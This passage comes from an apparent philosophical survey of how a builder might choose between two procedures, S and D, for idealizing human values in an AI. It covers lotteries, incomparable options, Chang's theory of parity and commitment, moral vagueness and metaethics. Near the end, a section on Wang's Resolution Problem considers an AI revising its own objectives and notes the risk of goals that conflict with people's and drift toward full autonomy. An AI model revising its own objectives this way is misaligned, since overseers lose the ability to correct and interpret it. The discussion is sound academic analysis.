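If the hybrid scores only 4 on both valuations, the even lottery beats it. Without the lottery, the dominance rule would permit the hybrid, since neither S nor D beats it on both valuations. So even a builder who would never toss a coin can use the lottery as a benchmark and reject any compromise that scores below 5 on both.

| Hybrid available | Even lottery under the dominance rule | Even lottery under the top-rank rule, v1 and v2 only | Even lottery under the top-rank rule, averages included |
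|---|---|---|---|
| None | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Scores 7 on both | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Scores 4 on both | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

These comparisons rely on the lottery's averages. But whichever way the toss lands, people will get 10 on one valuation and 0 on the other, which is neither better nor worse overall than the hybrid's 7 and 7. The builder therefore knows before the toss that the result will not be worse than the hybrid, so it isn't obvious that she has to prefer the hybrid.

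### Gambles over prizes that cannot be ranked

Philosophers have debated a similar question since Hare (2010) posed a puzzle about it in *Take the sugar*. In one version, you can take either of two closed boxes, one larger than the other. A fair coin toss has determined which box contains a voucher for a ski holiday and which contains one for a beach holiday. You have no preference between the holidays, and an extra dollar with either one wouldn't give you a preference. Someone then adds a dollar to the larger box. Are you required to take that box?

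Hare cautiously says yes. Under his theory, Prospectism, you consider every complete ranking consistent with your preferences. On each of them, the larger box has the higher expected value, because it offers the same chances of the same holidays plus a dollar. He also argues that every reason to take the smaller box is equally a reason to take the larger one, and the dollar is a further reason to take the larger one. A review of Hare's *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a rival theory, Deferentialism, under which you may defer to your better-informed self. If you could see inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them, so you may take either.

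Schoenfield also thinks you may take either box. She argues that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value, and here you already know that the larger box won't give you anything better than the smaller one would. She adds that the argument from reasons depends on how one describes the reasons. For example, "I would get whichever holiday is in the smaller box" is a reason to take the smaller box but not a reason to take the larger. Hare responds that even if you know two results are on a par, you may have a reason to take one option and no reason to take the other.

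Doody doesn't think that Schoenfield's argument refutes Prospectism, but he offers a different objection, which can be adapted to S and D. Suppose that machine L will run S or D, with equal chances, and score 0.85 points more than usual on both valuations. Machine M has a five-in-six chance of running the same procedure as L and scoring one extra point on both valuations, and a one-in-six chance of running the other procedure with no extra points. On each valuation, L's expected score is 5.85 and M's is about 5.83, so Prospectism requires choosing L. But M will probably score higher than L on both valuations, and it can't be worse overall, because the results are incomparable when the procedures differ. Doody finds it implausible that choosing M would be irrational.

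The alternatives to Prospectism have problems too. Under what Doody calls the Never Worse Principle, you may choose an option if you know it won't turn out worse than any of the others. This permits choosing the smaller box. But imagine a third box that always holds the same holiday as the larger one, without the dollar. The larger box is better than the third, and the third offers the same chances as the smaller one, yet the principle implies that you needn't prefer the larger box to the smaller. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory that obeys a principle of this kind will violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents an impossibility result, according to which no decision theory for such cases can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints at once.

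Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, side with Hare about the boxes. They defend the principle that you must prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances, but of prizes you prefer. This settles the case because the larger box offers the same chances of each holiday with a dollar added. It doesn't settle the choice between the hybrid and the even lottery, since the hybrid is not better than either S or D. To rule out the lottery, the builder needs the stronger principle that an option with a higher expected score on every valuation is better.

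Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom that conflicts with this stronger principle. Under Negative Dominance, you can prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Someone who can't rank the hybrid against S or D therefore can't prefer it to a lottery between them, even if the hybrid scores 7 on both valuations, and can't prefer the lottery even if the hybrid scores 4 on both. Lederman shows that the axiom conflicts with Independence, a standard principle of expected utility theory, if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options.

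The choice is easier if the compromise is very good. Suppose the hybrid scores 9.9 on both valuations. S is then a tenth of a point better on v1 but 9.9 points worse on v2, so it would be odd to call it a serious rival. Boot makes a similar point about a job that pays a few cents more than another but has a much worse working environment. The extra pay is negligible and can be ignored, so the better-paid job is plainly worse, even if salary and environment can't usually be traded off. By the same reasoning, the hybrid is plainly better than S and D, so the builder shouldn't include S or D in a lottery.

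A score of 7 is a closer case, because three points of fidelity may well matter. But Prospectism and the Never Worse Principle both allow her to run the hybrid, while only the latter allows her to hold the lottery. If she can't decide which principle is right, the hybrid looks safer.

### Repeated picks

Repeated picking can leave the builder worse off, as in the drift from S+ to D to S, and tossing a coin each time doesn't prevent it. Let D+ be D improved by one point on each valuation, so that it scores 1 on v1 and 11 on v2. Suppose the builder tosses a coin to choose between S+ and D+, then tosses again to decide whether to switch, from S+ to D or from D+ to S. She can't rank the options in either toss, but half the time she ends up with S, which is worse than S+ on both valuations, or D, which is worse than D+ on both. Her average score falls from 6 to 5.5 on each valuation. This is a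 simple money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with less than she could have had.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues that someone who ends up with less in this way need not be less rational. The argument compares two choosers. The first turned down S+ for D and can now exchange D for S. If she should avoid ending up with less than she could have had, she should keep D. The second turned down D+ for S and can now exchange S for D, so by the same reasoning she should keep S. But both now face the same choice between S and D. If only the options currently available matter, the first can't have more reason to take D while the second has more reason to take S.

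The article therefore denies that it is less rational to follow a sequence of choices that one knows will lead to a worse result. It argues that letting rejected options count would be the sunk cost fallacy, like finishing a half-built canal because of what the first half cost. It also compares one person's successive choices with those of two people. If two parents choose in turn for their child, and neither can rank the options in front of them, they may leave the child with something worse than the child could have had, although neither parent has made a mistake.

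Something similar could happen if one team picked a procedure and a later team replaced it. Even if neither team was irrational, people would be a point worse off on both valuations, so they have reason to want the teams to prevent this. The argument is compatible with their doing so, since the builder may use what she rejected to decide between options she can't otherwise rank, even though she doesn't have to. Doody notes that money pumps of this kind can't force anyone to lose, because declining the trades is always permissible.

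A simple remedy is for the builder never to accept an option that is worse on both valuations than one she has turned down. If she started with S+ and turned down D+, she would refuse D but could still switch to another version of D that scored at least as well as D+. This rule is less restrictive than the score in Williams's theory, under which she would ignore v2 from then on. Both remedies require a reliable record of earlier choices, including those made by other people.

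Another remedy is to randomize once, over complete plans. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes an agent that picks one of several permissible plans at the start, then acts as if it had complete preferences consistent with that plan. The builder could draw lots between "run S+ and keep it" and "run D+ and keep it", excluding any plan that switches from S+ to D or from D+ to S. The German article *rational Würfeln* ("throwing dice rationally") also starts from the idea that choosing at random seems rational when no option is inferior, and offers two ways to block the bad results of doing so repeatedly. In one, a single decision can be criticized only in light of earlier decisions. In the other, which relies on parity, each decision is definitely rational or irrational.

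### Counting the candidates and setting the odds

Even if the builder holds only one draw, she has to choose the odds. Under incomparability, she has no credences or proportions of sharpenings to match them to, and the dominance rule permits any odds between S and D. She has no reason to favour either procedure, but if she gives the candidates equal chances, the odds depend on how she lists them. If an engineer replaces S with two variants that differ only in whether the simulated people can keep a diary, giving every listed procedure an equal chance raises the chance of solitary reflection from 1/2 to 2/3. With ten variants, it would be 10/11.

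She could group similar candidates first and give each group an equal chance, but the groups can be just as arbitrary. Solitary reflection has a chance of 1/2 if the groups are "alone" and "with others", and 1/3 if they are "alone", "in pairs" and "all together". This is a serious problem for a lottery meant to prevent favouritism, because whoever draws up the list can largely decide the result while the draw still looks fair.

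She could reduce the risk by fixing the grouping rule before anyone submits a candidate and having people with no stake in S or D apply it. This would make the resulting odds harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't make them correct.

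## Parity: Ruth Chang's case for commitment over a coin toss

Ruth Chang thinks the options in a typical hard choice, such as one between two careers, are comparable but on a par, not equally good. She objects to settling such a choice with a coin toss, and thinks the chooser can instead give herself a reason to take one of the options.

### Why hard choices might involve parity

*Hard Choices* argues for parity partly by ruling out other explanations of why choices are hard. The lack of a common unit can't explain it, since a lifetime's achievement plainly contributes more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, even though the two share no unit. Chang argues against incomparability on the grounds that each way two options can relate should have its own fitting response.

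| How the options relate | Fitting response, according to Chang |
|---|---|
| One is better | Choose it |
| Equally good | Pick either, for example by tossing a coin |
| Incomparable | Plump for either, which is not an exercise of reason |
| On a par | Commit to one, or drift into one |

Picking and plumping are both arbitrary, but a person picks after concluding that the options are equally good and plumps without any conclusion to act on. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between joining the Free French and staying at home with his mother, and held that no reasons or values existed for him before he chose. Chang thinks plumping would be appropriate in a world like that. People choosing careers or partners seem to reason throughout, so she infers that their options are not incomparable. This inference depends heavily on the neat pairing in the table. Raz, who thinks it rational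 to take any eligible option, does not need a separate category of plumping.

Chang's positive argument is that values, unlike weight, have qualities as well as quantities. If one suitcase is neither heavier nor lighter than another, they weigh the same. But a proper bowl of lemon sorbet and a generous slice of pie are on a par, meaning that neither is more enjoyable and they aren't equally enjoyable either. Their different tastes don't prevent a comparison, since a thimbleful of the sorbet is less enjoyable than the pie.

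A similar argument works for S and D. A version of S that gave each person only five minutes to reflect would plainly be worse than D, even though S is solitary and D is collective. It would be strange if giving people more time made the two procedures impossible to compare. But parity also requires S and D to be in the same overall neighbourhood of value, and Chang leaves open how to draw that neighbourhood's boundaries.

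### How a commitment creates a reason

Chang calls her theory Hybrid Voluntarism because it gives reasons two sources. A "given" reason comes from something other than the will, such as the fact that a career in philosophy would be intellectually exciting. A "will-based" reason exists because someone has put her will behind a consideration. Someone choosing between philosophy and law might go through these steps:

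1. She weighs her given reasons and finds that they are on a par. Philosophy offers excitement and law offers financial security.
2. She puts her will behind a feature of one option, such as the excitement. She now stands for it, much as a parent stands for a child's interests.
3. The excitement becomes a will-based reason for her to choose philosophy, in addition to the given reason it already supplied.
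4. Her given and will-based reasons together may now favour philosophy. If they do, she should choose it.

Given reasons limit what a person can achieve through commitment. Kant thought that if all our reasons came from outside us, we would be slaves to them. Chang agrees, but thinks some of his followers allow too much freedom by making the will the only source of reasons, since a person could then will herself a reason to commit murder. On her theory, the will contributes only when the given reasons are on a par.

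A builder could put her will behind fidelity and so give herself a new reason to run S. If her reasons overall then favoured S, tossing a coin would be an ordinary mistake, because it would give the less well-supported procedure an even chance.

*Hard Choices* distinguishes a commitment from a promise, which another person has to accept and which triggers an existing reason to keep promises. It also distinguishes a commitment from a resolute choice, in which a person forms a plan in light of her past decisions and then holds herself to it. You can commit to a life with George, who has only been a casual fling, and withdraw the commitment a moment later. If you have married him by then, you may owe him alimony, but that obligation is a given reason.

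Chang objects that Raz counts a person's desire twice, and her own theory seems open to the same objection, since the excitement of philosophy counts once as a given reason and again as a will-based one. She answers that reasons with different sources are different reasons. In defence of will-based reasons, she compares committing to stipulating what a word means. Anyone who does either presupposes that it can succeed, and she finds it implausible that some independent principle would provide a given reason in response to an activity of this kind. But someone casting a spell also presupposes that it can succeed, so the argument shows at most that *if* commitments change our reasons, they do so by creating new ones.

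It is also unclear how far commitment escapes arbitrariness. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, accepts that reasons do not guide the act of committing. A builder therefore has no more reason to commit to fidelity than to correction, and when she commits she is as unguided as someone tossing a coin. After committing, however, she stands for fidelity and can cite it as her reason, whereas if a coin had selected S, she could say no more for S than she could before the toss.

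### Why drifting is allowed and a coin toss is not

According to *Hard Choices*, a person does not have to commit to an option. She can instead drift into it, which means choosing it intentionally without putting her will behind any of its features. For example, she might become a lawyer because it is the safest course or because it will please her parents. Her given reasons are on a par, so she does not act against them by drifting, and Chang counts drifting as rational.

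This makes it harder to see what is wrong with tossing a coin. Chang calls a coin toss between two such careers "intrinsically irrational", and argues for this by saying that the careers are not equally good. That removes the usual justification for a toss, but it doesn't show that tossing is a mistake. A person who drifts also seems to leave herself out of the decision almost as much as one who tosses a coin.

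Chang's later paper suggests a better explanation. She says there that a person who drifts chooses an option because of something that already counts in its favour. A builder who drifts into S might run it because it preserves people's starting values, whereas a builder who tosses a coin runs S because the coin landed heads, which is not a merit of S.

The difference is quite thin. A builder could toss a coin, see that it favours S, and then run S because it preserves people's starting values. She would have drifted into S, and the coin would only have drawn her attention to S's merits. Psychologists have also suggested that a toss can help people discover what they want, because they notice their relief or disappointment at the result. A builder could use a coin this way too and then commit to a procedure. Chang's view does seem to exclude a binding draw, in which the builder must run whichever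 procedure comes up simply because it came up.

### Resolutional remainder

Many philosophers who write about hard choices think they are cases of vagueness, and this view is the most direct rival to Chang's. Her first argument against it is that stipulation settles vague cases but not hard ones. If the actor Jason Statham is a borderline case of baldness, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and nothing is left to decide. But if someone torn between investment banking and interior design stipulates that banking is better, how the two careers compare remains as open as before. Chang calls what is left unresolved the "resolutional remainder". Similarly, a builder could stipulate that "better idealization" means the more faithful one, which would make S better by definition, but she would still have to decide whether to run it.

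Williams replied to an earlier version of the argument, published in 2002. In it, Jack has to put Herbert, who is borderline bald, into either the "bald" pile or the "not bald" pile. Jack can toss a coin and think no more about it. Williams agrees, but thinks this is because the stakes are low. He offers another example with Alpha and the Cabinet, the machine that makes it indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, the man who walks out of it. Alpha will receive some goods, and must choose whether Omega or a third person, Beta, will do forced labour to pay for them. Omega would have to work twice as hard as Beta for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, he should choose Omega, because the person who does the work would then be the one who benefits. If he isn't, he should choose Beta, who would suffer less. Williams thinks tossing a coin here would be as callous as in a momentous conflict of values,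 and that whatever Alpha did, he would go on wondering whether it was right.

Williams then explains why the doubt persists. Someone in the same position who made the opposite judgement will think Alpha acted wrongly, and Alpha will think the same of that person. Both reached their judgement by the same groundless method, so each must admit the method is unreliable. Alpha is therefore repeatedly tempted to reopen the question. By contrast, someone who can save only one of two cats from a burning house may grieve for the other, but need not wonder whether she should have saved it instead.

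Chang replies that Williams explains how choosers feel, but the remainder concerns how the options relate. The remainder can exist even when very little is at stake. If a teacher arbitrarily declares that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's, she has not settled how the two compare, even if nobody minds. On Chang's view, the simple explanation is that the paintings are on a par and her declaration is false. Chang adds that if stipulation never resolves vagueness about values, calling a hard choice vague does not explain it.

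This is a good argument against the view that hard choices depend on imprecise words. It is less convincing against Williams, because Alpha can't make himself Omega by stipulation either. Chang claims that we can resolve even this kind of indeterminacy by stipulating which of several possible worlds is the actual one, but it is hard to see how a stipulation could do that. If it can't, Alpha's case leaves a remainder even though it involves no parity.

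### Normative leakage

The other argument concerns what Chang calls "normative leakage", which occurred when the AI drifted from S+ to D to S. In her example, someone turns down a banking job for one in design, then leaves design for the same banking job without its year-end bonus.

Most theories of vagueness treat such a sequence as a mistake, because on any one sharpening, if design is better than banking with the bonus, it must also be better than banking without it. Chang thinks this is a defect in the theories, since a rational person may change direction even at a loss. She imagines Easy World, where everyone can always see which option is better or that two options are equal. People there would never decide for themselves how to live. Their reasons would determine every choice of career, home and spouse, and even when to toss a coin. In her view, hard choices are valuable because they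 leave people free to determine the course of their own lives, including by changing direction at a loss.

Chang seems to have changed her emphasis on this point. Williams counts it in favour of his theory that it explains why earlier choices bind later ones, an idea he takes from a 2005 article by Chang. She argued there that a person's other choices must limit what that person may do, to prevent such losses. She now says that a commitment can have this effect but need not. A builder who commits to correction and runs D may have more reason to keep D than to switch to S, but she can switch if she later withdraws the commitment. John Broome, who believes hard choices are vague, allows that the mistake may lie mostly in the person's first choice rather than in her change of mind. Chang replies that the person need not have made a mistake at all.

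Chang limits leakage by requiring that the options be on a par each time, but this limit can fail to prevent large losses. Suppose each switch between procedures lowers the score by one point on each valuation. An AI that switches from S to D loses 11 points on v1 and gains 9 on v2. If it switches back, it gains 9 on v1 and loses 11 on v2. On the model Schoenfield describes, options are on a par if the valuations rank them differently, so every switch is between options on a par, no matter how many came before. After ten switches, the AI would be running S again with scores of 0 on v1 and −10 on v2 instead of 10 and 0.

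The argument from Easy World also applies less well to a builder. A designer who goes back to banking bears the burden of the change herself, and in return she gets to redirect her own life. If a builder keeps changing her mind about S and D, the burden falls on other people.

### Experiments on coin tosses

The philosopher Peter Schaber claimed in 1994 that people consider a coin toss inappropriate when options are only roughly equal. Chang's claim is about what people should do, but both claims rest partly on the intuition that it is wrong to settle a hard choice with a coin. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, tested whether other people share this intuition.

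They recruited 146 people online and randomly assigned each to think about drinks, events or university courses. Participants named two options where they couldn't tell which was better, then imagined a 5% discount on one of them. If the discount made that option better, the researchers classified the original choice as simple, meaning that the options had been equally good. If neither was better even with the discount, they classified it as hard. The researchers then asked whether flipping a coin would be an appropriate way to make the original choice.

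| Options | Approved of a coin in simple cases | Approved of a coin in hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 21 of 33 (64%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Events | 18 of 24 (75%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Courses | 14 of 25 (56%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |

None of the differences between simple and hard cases was statistically significant, even when the researchers repeated the study with the coin question before the discount. In total, 58% of participants with a hard choice approved of the coin, compared with 65% of those with a simple one. This counts against Schaber's claim that people generally disapprove. But the groups were small, so the results don't rule out a moderate difference between hard and simple cases.

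The method of identifying hard cases is a more serious problem. In a companion study of 151 people, Reuter and Messerli asked participants with hard choices whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price. Only 6 of 21 said yes for drinks and 3 of 14 for events, although 17 of 29 did for courses. If someone doesn't think a discount makes tea a better option, she has no reason to prefer discounted tea to coffee even if tea and coffee were equally good. Some of the supposedly hard choices may therefore have been ties, which would help hide any difference. Reuter and Messerli resist defining hard choices more strictly, because many of the standard examples would then be hard for only a tiny fraction of people.

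Their other coin-toss study varied the importance of the choice. They asked 161 people to name two countries they couldn't choose between, and to imagine living in one of them for either one year or 25 years. Of the 83 people who considered one year, 62 (75%) thought tossing a coin would be appropriate, compared with 39 of the 78 (50%) who considered 25 years. The difference was highly significant, but the researchers did not report hard and simple choices separately. The result suggests that people object to tossing a coin when a choice is important, whether or not it is hard.

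People may also dislike coin tosses between options that are clearly equal. A judge in New York City flipped a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, reports that critics thought the method offended society's commitment to rationality, though they did not object to the sentence itself. *Decisions by Coin Toss: Inappropriate but Fair* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) discusses the case. According to Shao, participants in one of Keren and Teigen's studies sometimes endorsed random procedures in theory but refused to use them in practice, even after learning that the options had equal weight. Chang allows coin tosses between equals, so an aversion that extends to equal options does not support her distinction between equality and parity.

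Shao thinks the aversion is largely a mistake, because a coin toss can reduce regret by making people feel less responsible for a bad result. Suppose a diner is 51% confident that restaurant A is better than restaurant B, and a meal is worth 10 at the better one and 5 at the other. Ignoring regret, A is worth 7.55, B is worth 7.45 and a coin toss is worth 7.5. The coin toss is therefore better than choosing A if it lowers his expected regret by more than 0.05 relative to that choice. This may be good advice for a diner, but it suits the judge poorly, because the defendant gains nothing from the judge's peace of mind and might reasonably want him to feel responsible. People who have to live under S or D could raise the same objection to a builder who tosses a coin.

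Reuter and Messerli acknowledge that most people's approval of a coin toss doesn't make it appropriate. But surveys can weaken an argument that relies on intuition. Philosophers usually illustrate hard choices with careers, marriages and wars, where a coin toss may seem wrong because the stakes are high, not because the options are on a par. If so, the intuition gives Chang little support, and she needs an independent argument.

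Reuter and Messerli attribute to Chang the argument that people need to identify with their decisions in hard cases and can't do so if they decide by tossing a coin. They doubt that people have this need when the choice is trivial. Chang doesn't have to claim that they do, since she allows people to drift into an option. But without that claim, her objection to the coin rests mainly on the small difference between drifting and tossing.

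### Wang's Resolution Problem

Chang discusses hard choices in AI in *Human in the Loop!*, a 2024 book chapter. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, quotes her complaint that current technological design "makes no room for hard choices". Chang accepts that some sophisticated systems account for uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy, but she regards hard choices as different from these and favours keeping a human in the loop.

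Wang thinks Chang raises an important question but criticizes her answer. Chang doesn't specify which kinds of AI she means, or explain why an AI should recognize hard choices when nobody requires this of older computer programs. Her theory also concerns agents that respond to reasons, and it is doubtful that AI systems are agents of that kind.

Even an AI that could recognize a hard choice would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. In Wang's sense, an agent resolves a hard choice by forming a preference it didn't have before, through deliberation that changes the agent itself. An AI that picks an option at random acts without resolving the choice. Some AI systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but people design the rules for doing so, for their own purposes. Wang knows of no technology that would let an AI reconsider its objectives as freely as people reconsider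 theirs.

| Response | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Refer the choice to a person | Some value trade-offs may belong to people alone | Often too slow, and can defeat the purpose of using an AI |
| Pick at random | Fast, cheap and perhaps fairer | Unfitting for some weighty choices; reduces the AI's accountability |
| Let the AI revise its objectives | May be needed where neither of the others is suitable; could make an AI accountable for the choice | The AI's goals may come to conflict with people's and be harder to interpret; may take over decisions that belong to people |

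It would be dangerous for a self-driving car to refer every hard choice to its driver, since it may face many about how to distribute risk among people on the road. Random picking avoids the delay of referral. Wang has no objection to it for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems wrong for a choice like that of Sartre's young man. Randomizing also partly releases an AI from accountability, because it cuts the causal link between the AI's internal states and what it does. Wang concedes that this matters only if an AI can be accountable at all, which most philosophers seem to doubt.

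An AI could avoid both problems by revising its own objectives, even if only within set bounds. But Wang warns that there may be little difference between this and full autonomy, and declines to say whether the risk is worth taking.

Referral looks more attractive for the choice between S and D than for driving, because the builder can choose before the AI does anything, rather than in a fraction of a second. Accountability is also a weaker objection to a lottery here, because the builder remains responsible for setting it up. Shao gives the example of Harvey Dent, the Batman villain whom we blame for killing people even though he flips a coin to decide whether to do it.

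Letting the AI revise its objectives would be especially awkward here, because the objective in question is the standard by which it works out what everyone values. If the AI came to prefer fidelity over correction, its own preference would determine how it interpreted people's values.

### Who could commit to S or D

If a person makes the choice, Chang's theory lets her commit, but it is not obvious whose commitment should count. A builder who puts her will behind fidelity gives only herself a reason to run S. *Hard Choices* describes commitment as a solo activity, and two people in the same situation can commit to different careers without either being wrong. So the builder's commitment may explain why she ran S, but someone who has committed to correction can still ask why he should live with the result.

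The people whose values the AI will extrapolate have a better claim to decide. But some of them would commit to fidelity and others to correction, and most would probably commit to neither. They would need a way to combine their commitments, such as a vote, and the minority would still have will-based reasons to favor the other option.

Asking people's idealized selves wouldn't help either, because the builder would have to choose S or D to find out what those selves were like, and each procedure might produce people who approved of it.

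Commitment also causes problems inside each procedure. Suppose that a simulated version of Fred, in S, has to weigh loyalty against honesty and finds them on a par. He can't settle which to stand for by learning more facts or thinking longer. If he commits to loyalty in one run of S and to honesty in another, S will return different values for the same man, though he made no mistake in either run. It is also doubtful that a simulated commitment would give the real Fred a reason, since on Chang's theory his will-based reasons come from his own will. S could instead stop at such points and leave the choice to the real Fred, which would fit her theory better but give the AI less to act on.

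Chang's view may still allow a lottery. She objects to treating parity between S and D as a reason to toss a coin, as if they were equally good. But a public draw has merits of its own, such as being hard for any faction to influence. An even draw averages 5 on each valuation, so on Schoenfield's model it is on a par with both S and D. The builder could put her will behind the draw's impartiality, and might then have most reason to hold it. People who disagreed about fidelity and correction could also commit to the draw.

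## What each metaethical view implies for a lottery

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A builder's metaethical view affects what she should conclude when S and D give different results. If the procedures discover what is already valuable, at least one of the results must be wrong. But if running a procedure helps to make its result valuable, S and D can differ without either malfunctioning, just as two voting systems can elect different people.

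The contrast goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. In *Moral Vagueness*, Constantinescu calls judgements "Socratic" if they track properties that exist independently of them, and "Euthyphronic" if they help determine what the properties are.

### Moral realism

The moral realists discussed here hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes or wants. For them, S and D are ways of finding out these facts. If S leads people to conclude that retribution is sometimes right, and D leads the same people to conclude that it never is, at most one conclusion is true. The builder is normally uncertain which, so the expected-value argument for choosing the best-supported procedure applies.

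Realism also affects how much v1 and v2 matter. If people start out with mistaken values, a procedure that stays close to those values preserves the mistakes. So fidelity matters to a realist only if the starting values are good evidence about the moral facts, or if one of those facts is that people's own values deserve respect. This gives a realist some reason to prefer D, though a group can also talk itself into an error its members would have avoided alone.

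A realist might also be able to use both procedures. Suppose S answers yes-or-no moral questions correctly 70% of the time and D 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and on the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so when they agree, they are right about 78% of the time. When they disagree, S is right about 61% of the time, and tossing a coin would reduce that to 50%. Their errors would not be independent in practice, because both procedures start with the same people and the same facts, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than the 78% figure suggests. But the realist still has no reason to toss a coin when they disagree, unless she thinks they are equally reliable.

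### Realism and moral vagueness

A realist can believe that some moral questions have no answer. Constantinescu gives the example of Abe, a psychotherapist who has promised to spend Saturday with his family but gets a call from Ben, a patient in crisis. It is clearly permissible for Abe to leave for an hour to see Ben, and clearly impermissible for him to leave for eight, since he has made a promise and other therapists are available. Some visits of intermediate length, perhaps two hours, are neither clearly permissible nor clearly impermissible. One extra minute never seems to make the difference, but if it never did, eight hours would be permissible too. The same paradox arises for words like "bald" and "heap".

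Some realists use this vagueness to answer the objection that if there were moral facts, careful people would not keep disagreeing about them. Constantinescu quotes Russ Shafer-Landau and Derek Parfit, who both reply that some moral questions may have no answer. Shafer-Landau adds that this could explain why even idealized agents would sometimes fail to converge. If he is right, two flawless idealization procedures could give different results because the moral question has no answer.

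Constantinescu argues that this reply creates a difficulty for non-naturalists, who think moral properties are independent of our minds and can't be reduced to natural ones. If Abe's two-hour visit is a borderline case, either permissibility is itself vague, or it is sharp and the vagueness has some other source.

On one account of vague properties, independent facts settle the clear cases and speakers' conventions help settle the borderline ones. But whether a case is borderline can depend on the comparison. Someone may be borderline generous compared with most people but clearly not generous compared with the philosopher Peter Singer. Speakers' conventions would then help settle whether he is generous in the first comparison but play no part in the second. Constantinescu thinks this threatens the principle that a thing's moral properties depend on its natural ones. If permissibility is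 sharp, there may be an exact minute at which Abe's visit becomes impermissible, though nobody could know which. Constantinescu doubts that non-naturalists can accept such hidden facts while also claiming that moral facts give people reasons and depend on natural facts. Naturalists can accept vague properties more easily, because they can treat the permissible acts as a set with fuzzy edges.

Schoenfield's *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016) argues that robust realists who accept moral vagueness must locate it in the world. By "ontic" she means that the vagueness would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. She contrasts two examples. Nobody worries about whether the apple variety Kidd's Orange Red is really red, because that seems to be a question about how to use a word. But a father watching his two-year-old in a park may look away for one second and not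 for five minutes, and whether he may look away for 30 seconds seems to be a question about what he owes his daughter.

Schoenfield argues by elimination that neither loose language nor ignorance can explain such cases if realism is true. To test the explanation from language, she imagines a community that uses "permissible" slightly more liberally than we do and applies it to a 50-second lapse that we would call impermissible. On a "shifty" view, what they say is true because their word refers to something different from ours, while on a "rigid" view both words refer to the same thing. She thinks both views cause serious problems for realists. She accepts that people who find ontic vagueness incredible may take her argument as a reason to give up robust realism or to deny that morality is vague.

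Other philosophers have defended the explanations she rules out. *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) objects that her case against the shifty view assumes we could settle indeterminate moral questions by studying how people use words. *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness* develops a realist version of that view. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends the explanation from ignorance, which applies epistemicism to moral words.

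If Schoenfield is right, giving the people in S and D more information or more time might never produce an answer, because there may not be one. The choice between the procedures could then be indeterminate, in which case, under Williams's rule, the builder should choose one outright instead of holding a lottery. If the explanation from ignorance is right, she faces ordinary uncertainty.

The examples so far concern a single word, but the builder needs to compare two procedures. *Vague Comparisons* (Constantinescu 2016) defends John Broome's view that hard comparisons, such as whether poetry or prose is the greater form of literature, are vague too. A realist could treat "S is a better idealization than D" as vague in the same way. She could instead hold that the moral facts place S and D on a par, in which case she could commit to one of them, as Chang proposes.

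### Idealizing subjectivism and the problem of too many selves

Joshua Gert has observed that believers in objective value often think people have many equally reasonable options. The strengths of a person's desires, by contrast, might all be comparable and so point to one best option. But idealization makes it doubtful that subjectivists therefore have less use for a lottery.

According to idealizing subjectivism, something is valuable for a person if, and *because*, she would want it after a suitable idealization. A realist can agree that Fred would want what is good if he knew enough, but thinks he would want it because it is good. The subjectivist thinks there is no further fact about Fred's good for the procedure to discover.

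Idealization removes some of a person's options. Someone may want to be a famous athlete only because he doesn't realize how boring the training would be. Idealization also adds options. A person who has never heard of kiwi fruit has some reason to try one if she would love it. There may also be a great many whole lives that she would want if she knew about them.

Greenie, a hypothetical person, wants health, happiness, stimulating work and close relationships, and has an especially strong desire to protect the environment. She might live equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology banker in Brussels. Being an eco-terrorist might fulfil her just as much. A believer in objective value can rule that life out by appealing to reasons not to kill people that don't depend on what she wants. A subjectivist can't rule it out if the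 terrorist's desires are well informed and fit together.

Perhaps a single ideal Greenie could survey all these lives and would find them equally attractive, in which case her advice would not favor any of them. Or perhaps no single mind could combine such different outlooks. There would then be several ideal Greenies, each an informed and coherent version of the same woman. The terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life, and the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist.

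S and D could easily produce two such versions of one person. If both procedures qualify as idealizations and they disagree, then either it is indeterminate what is good for her, or she has two conceptions of her good with no ranking between them. Nobody knows what she would want after either procedure, so some ordinary uncertainty remains as well.

An obvious tie-breaker is conservatism, which favours the ideal self that keeps the most of the person's present values. This would favour v1 and therefore S, but the answer may change depending on whether we count her values by number, by strength or by how long she has held them. It is also unclear why a subjectivist may appeal to conservatism. If keeping present values is part of what idealizing means, every ideal self has already kept enough of them to qualify. If conservatism is a separate value, it comes from outside the person, which is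 what subjectivists object to in realism. People idealize because their present values may rest on mistakes, so it is doubtful that staying close to those values is a merit. An ideal self who has changed a lot is also just as much a version of Greenie as one who has changed a little.

### Voting, trusteeship and the coin

Another solution is to let the ideal selves vote. Suppose Greenie has five, who rank three lives as follows:

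- Two prefer terrorist to conservationist to banker.
- Two prefer banker to conservationist to terrorist.
- One prefers conservationist to banker to terrorist.

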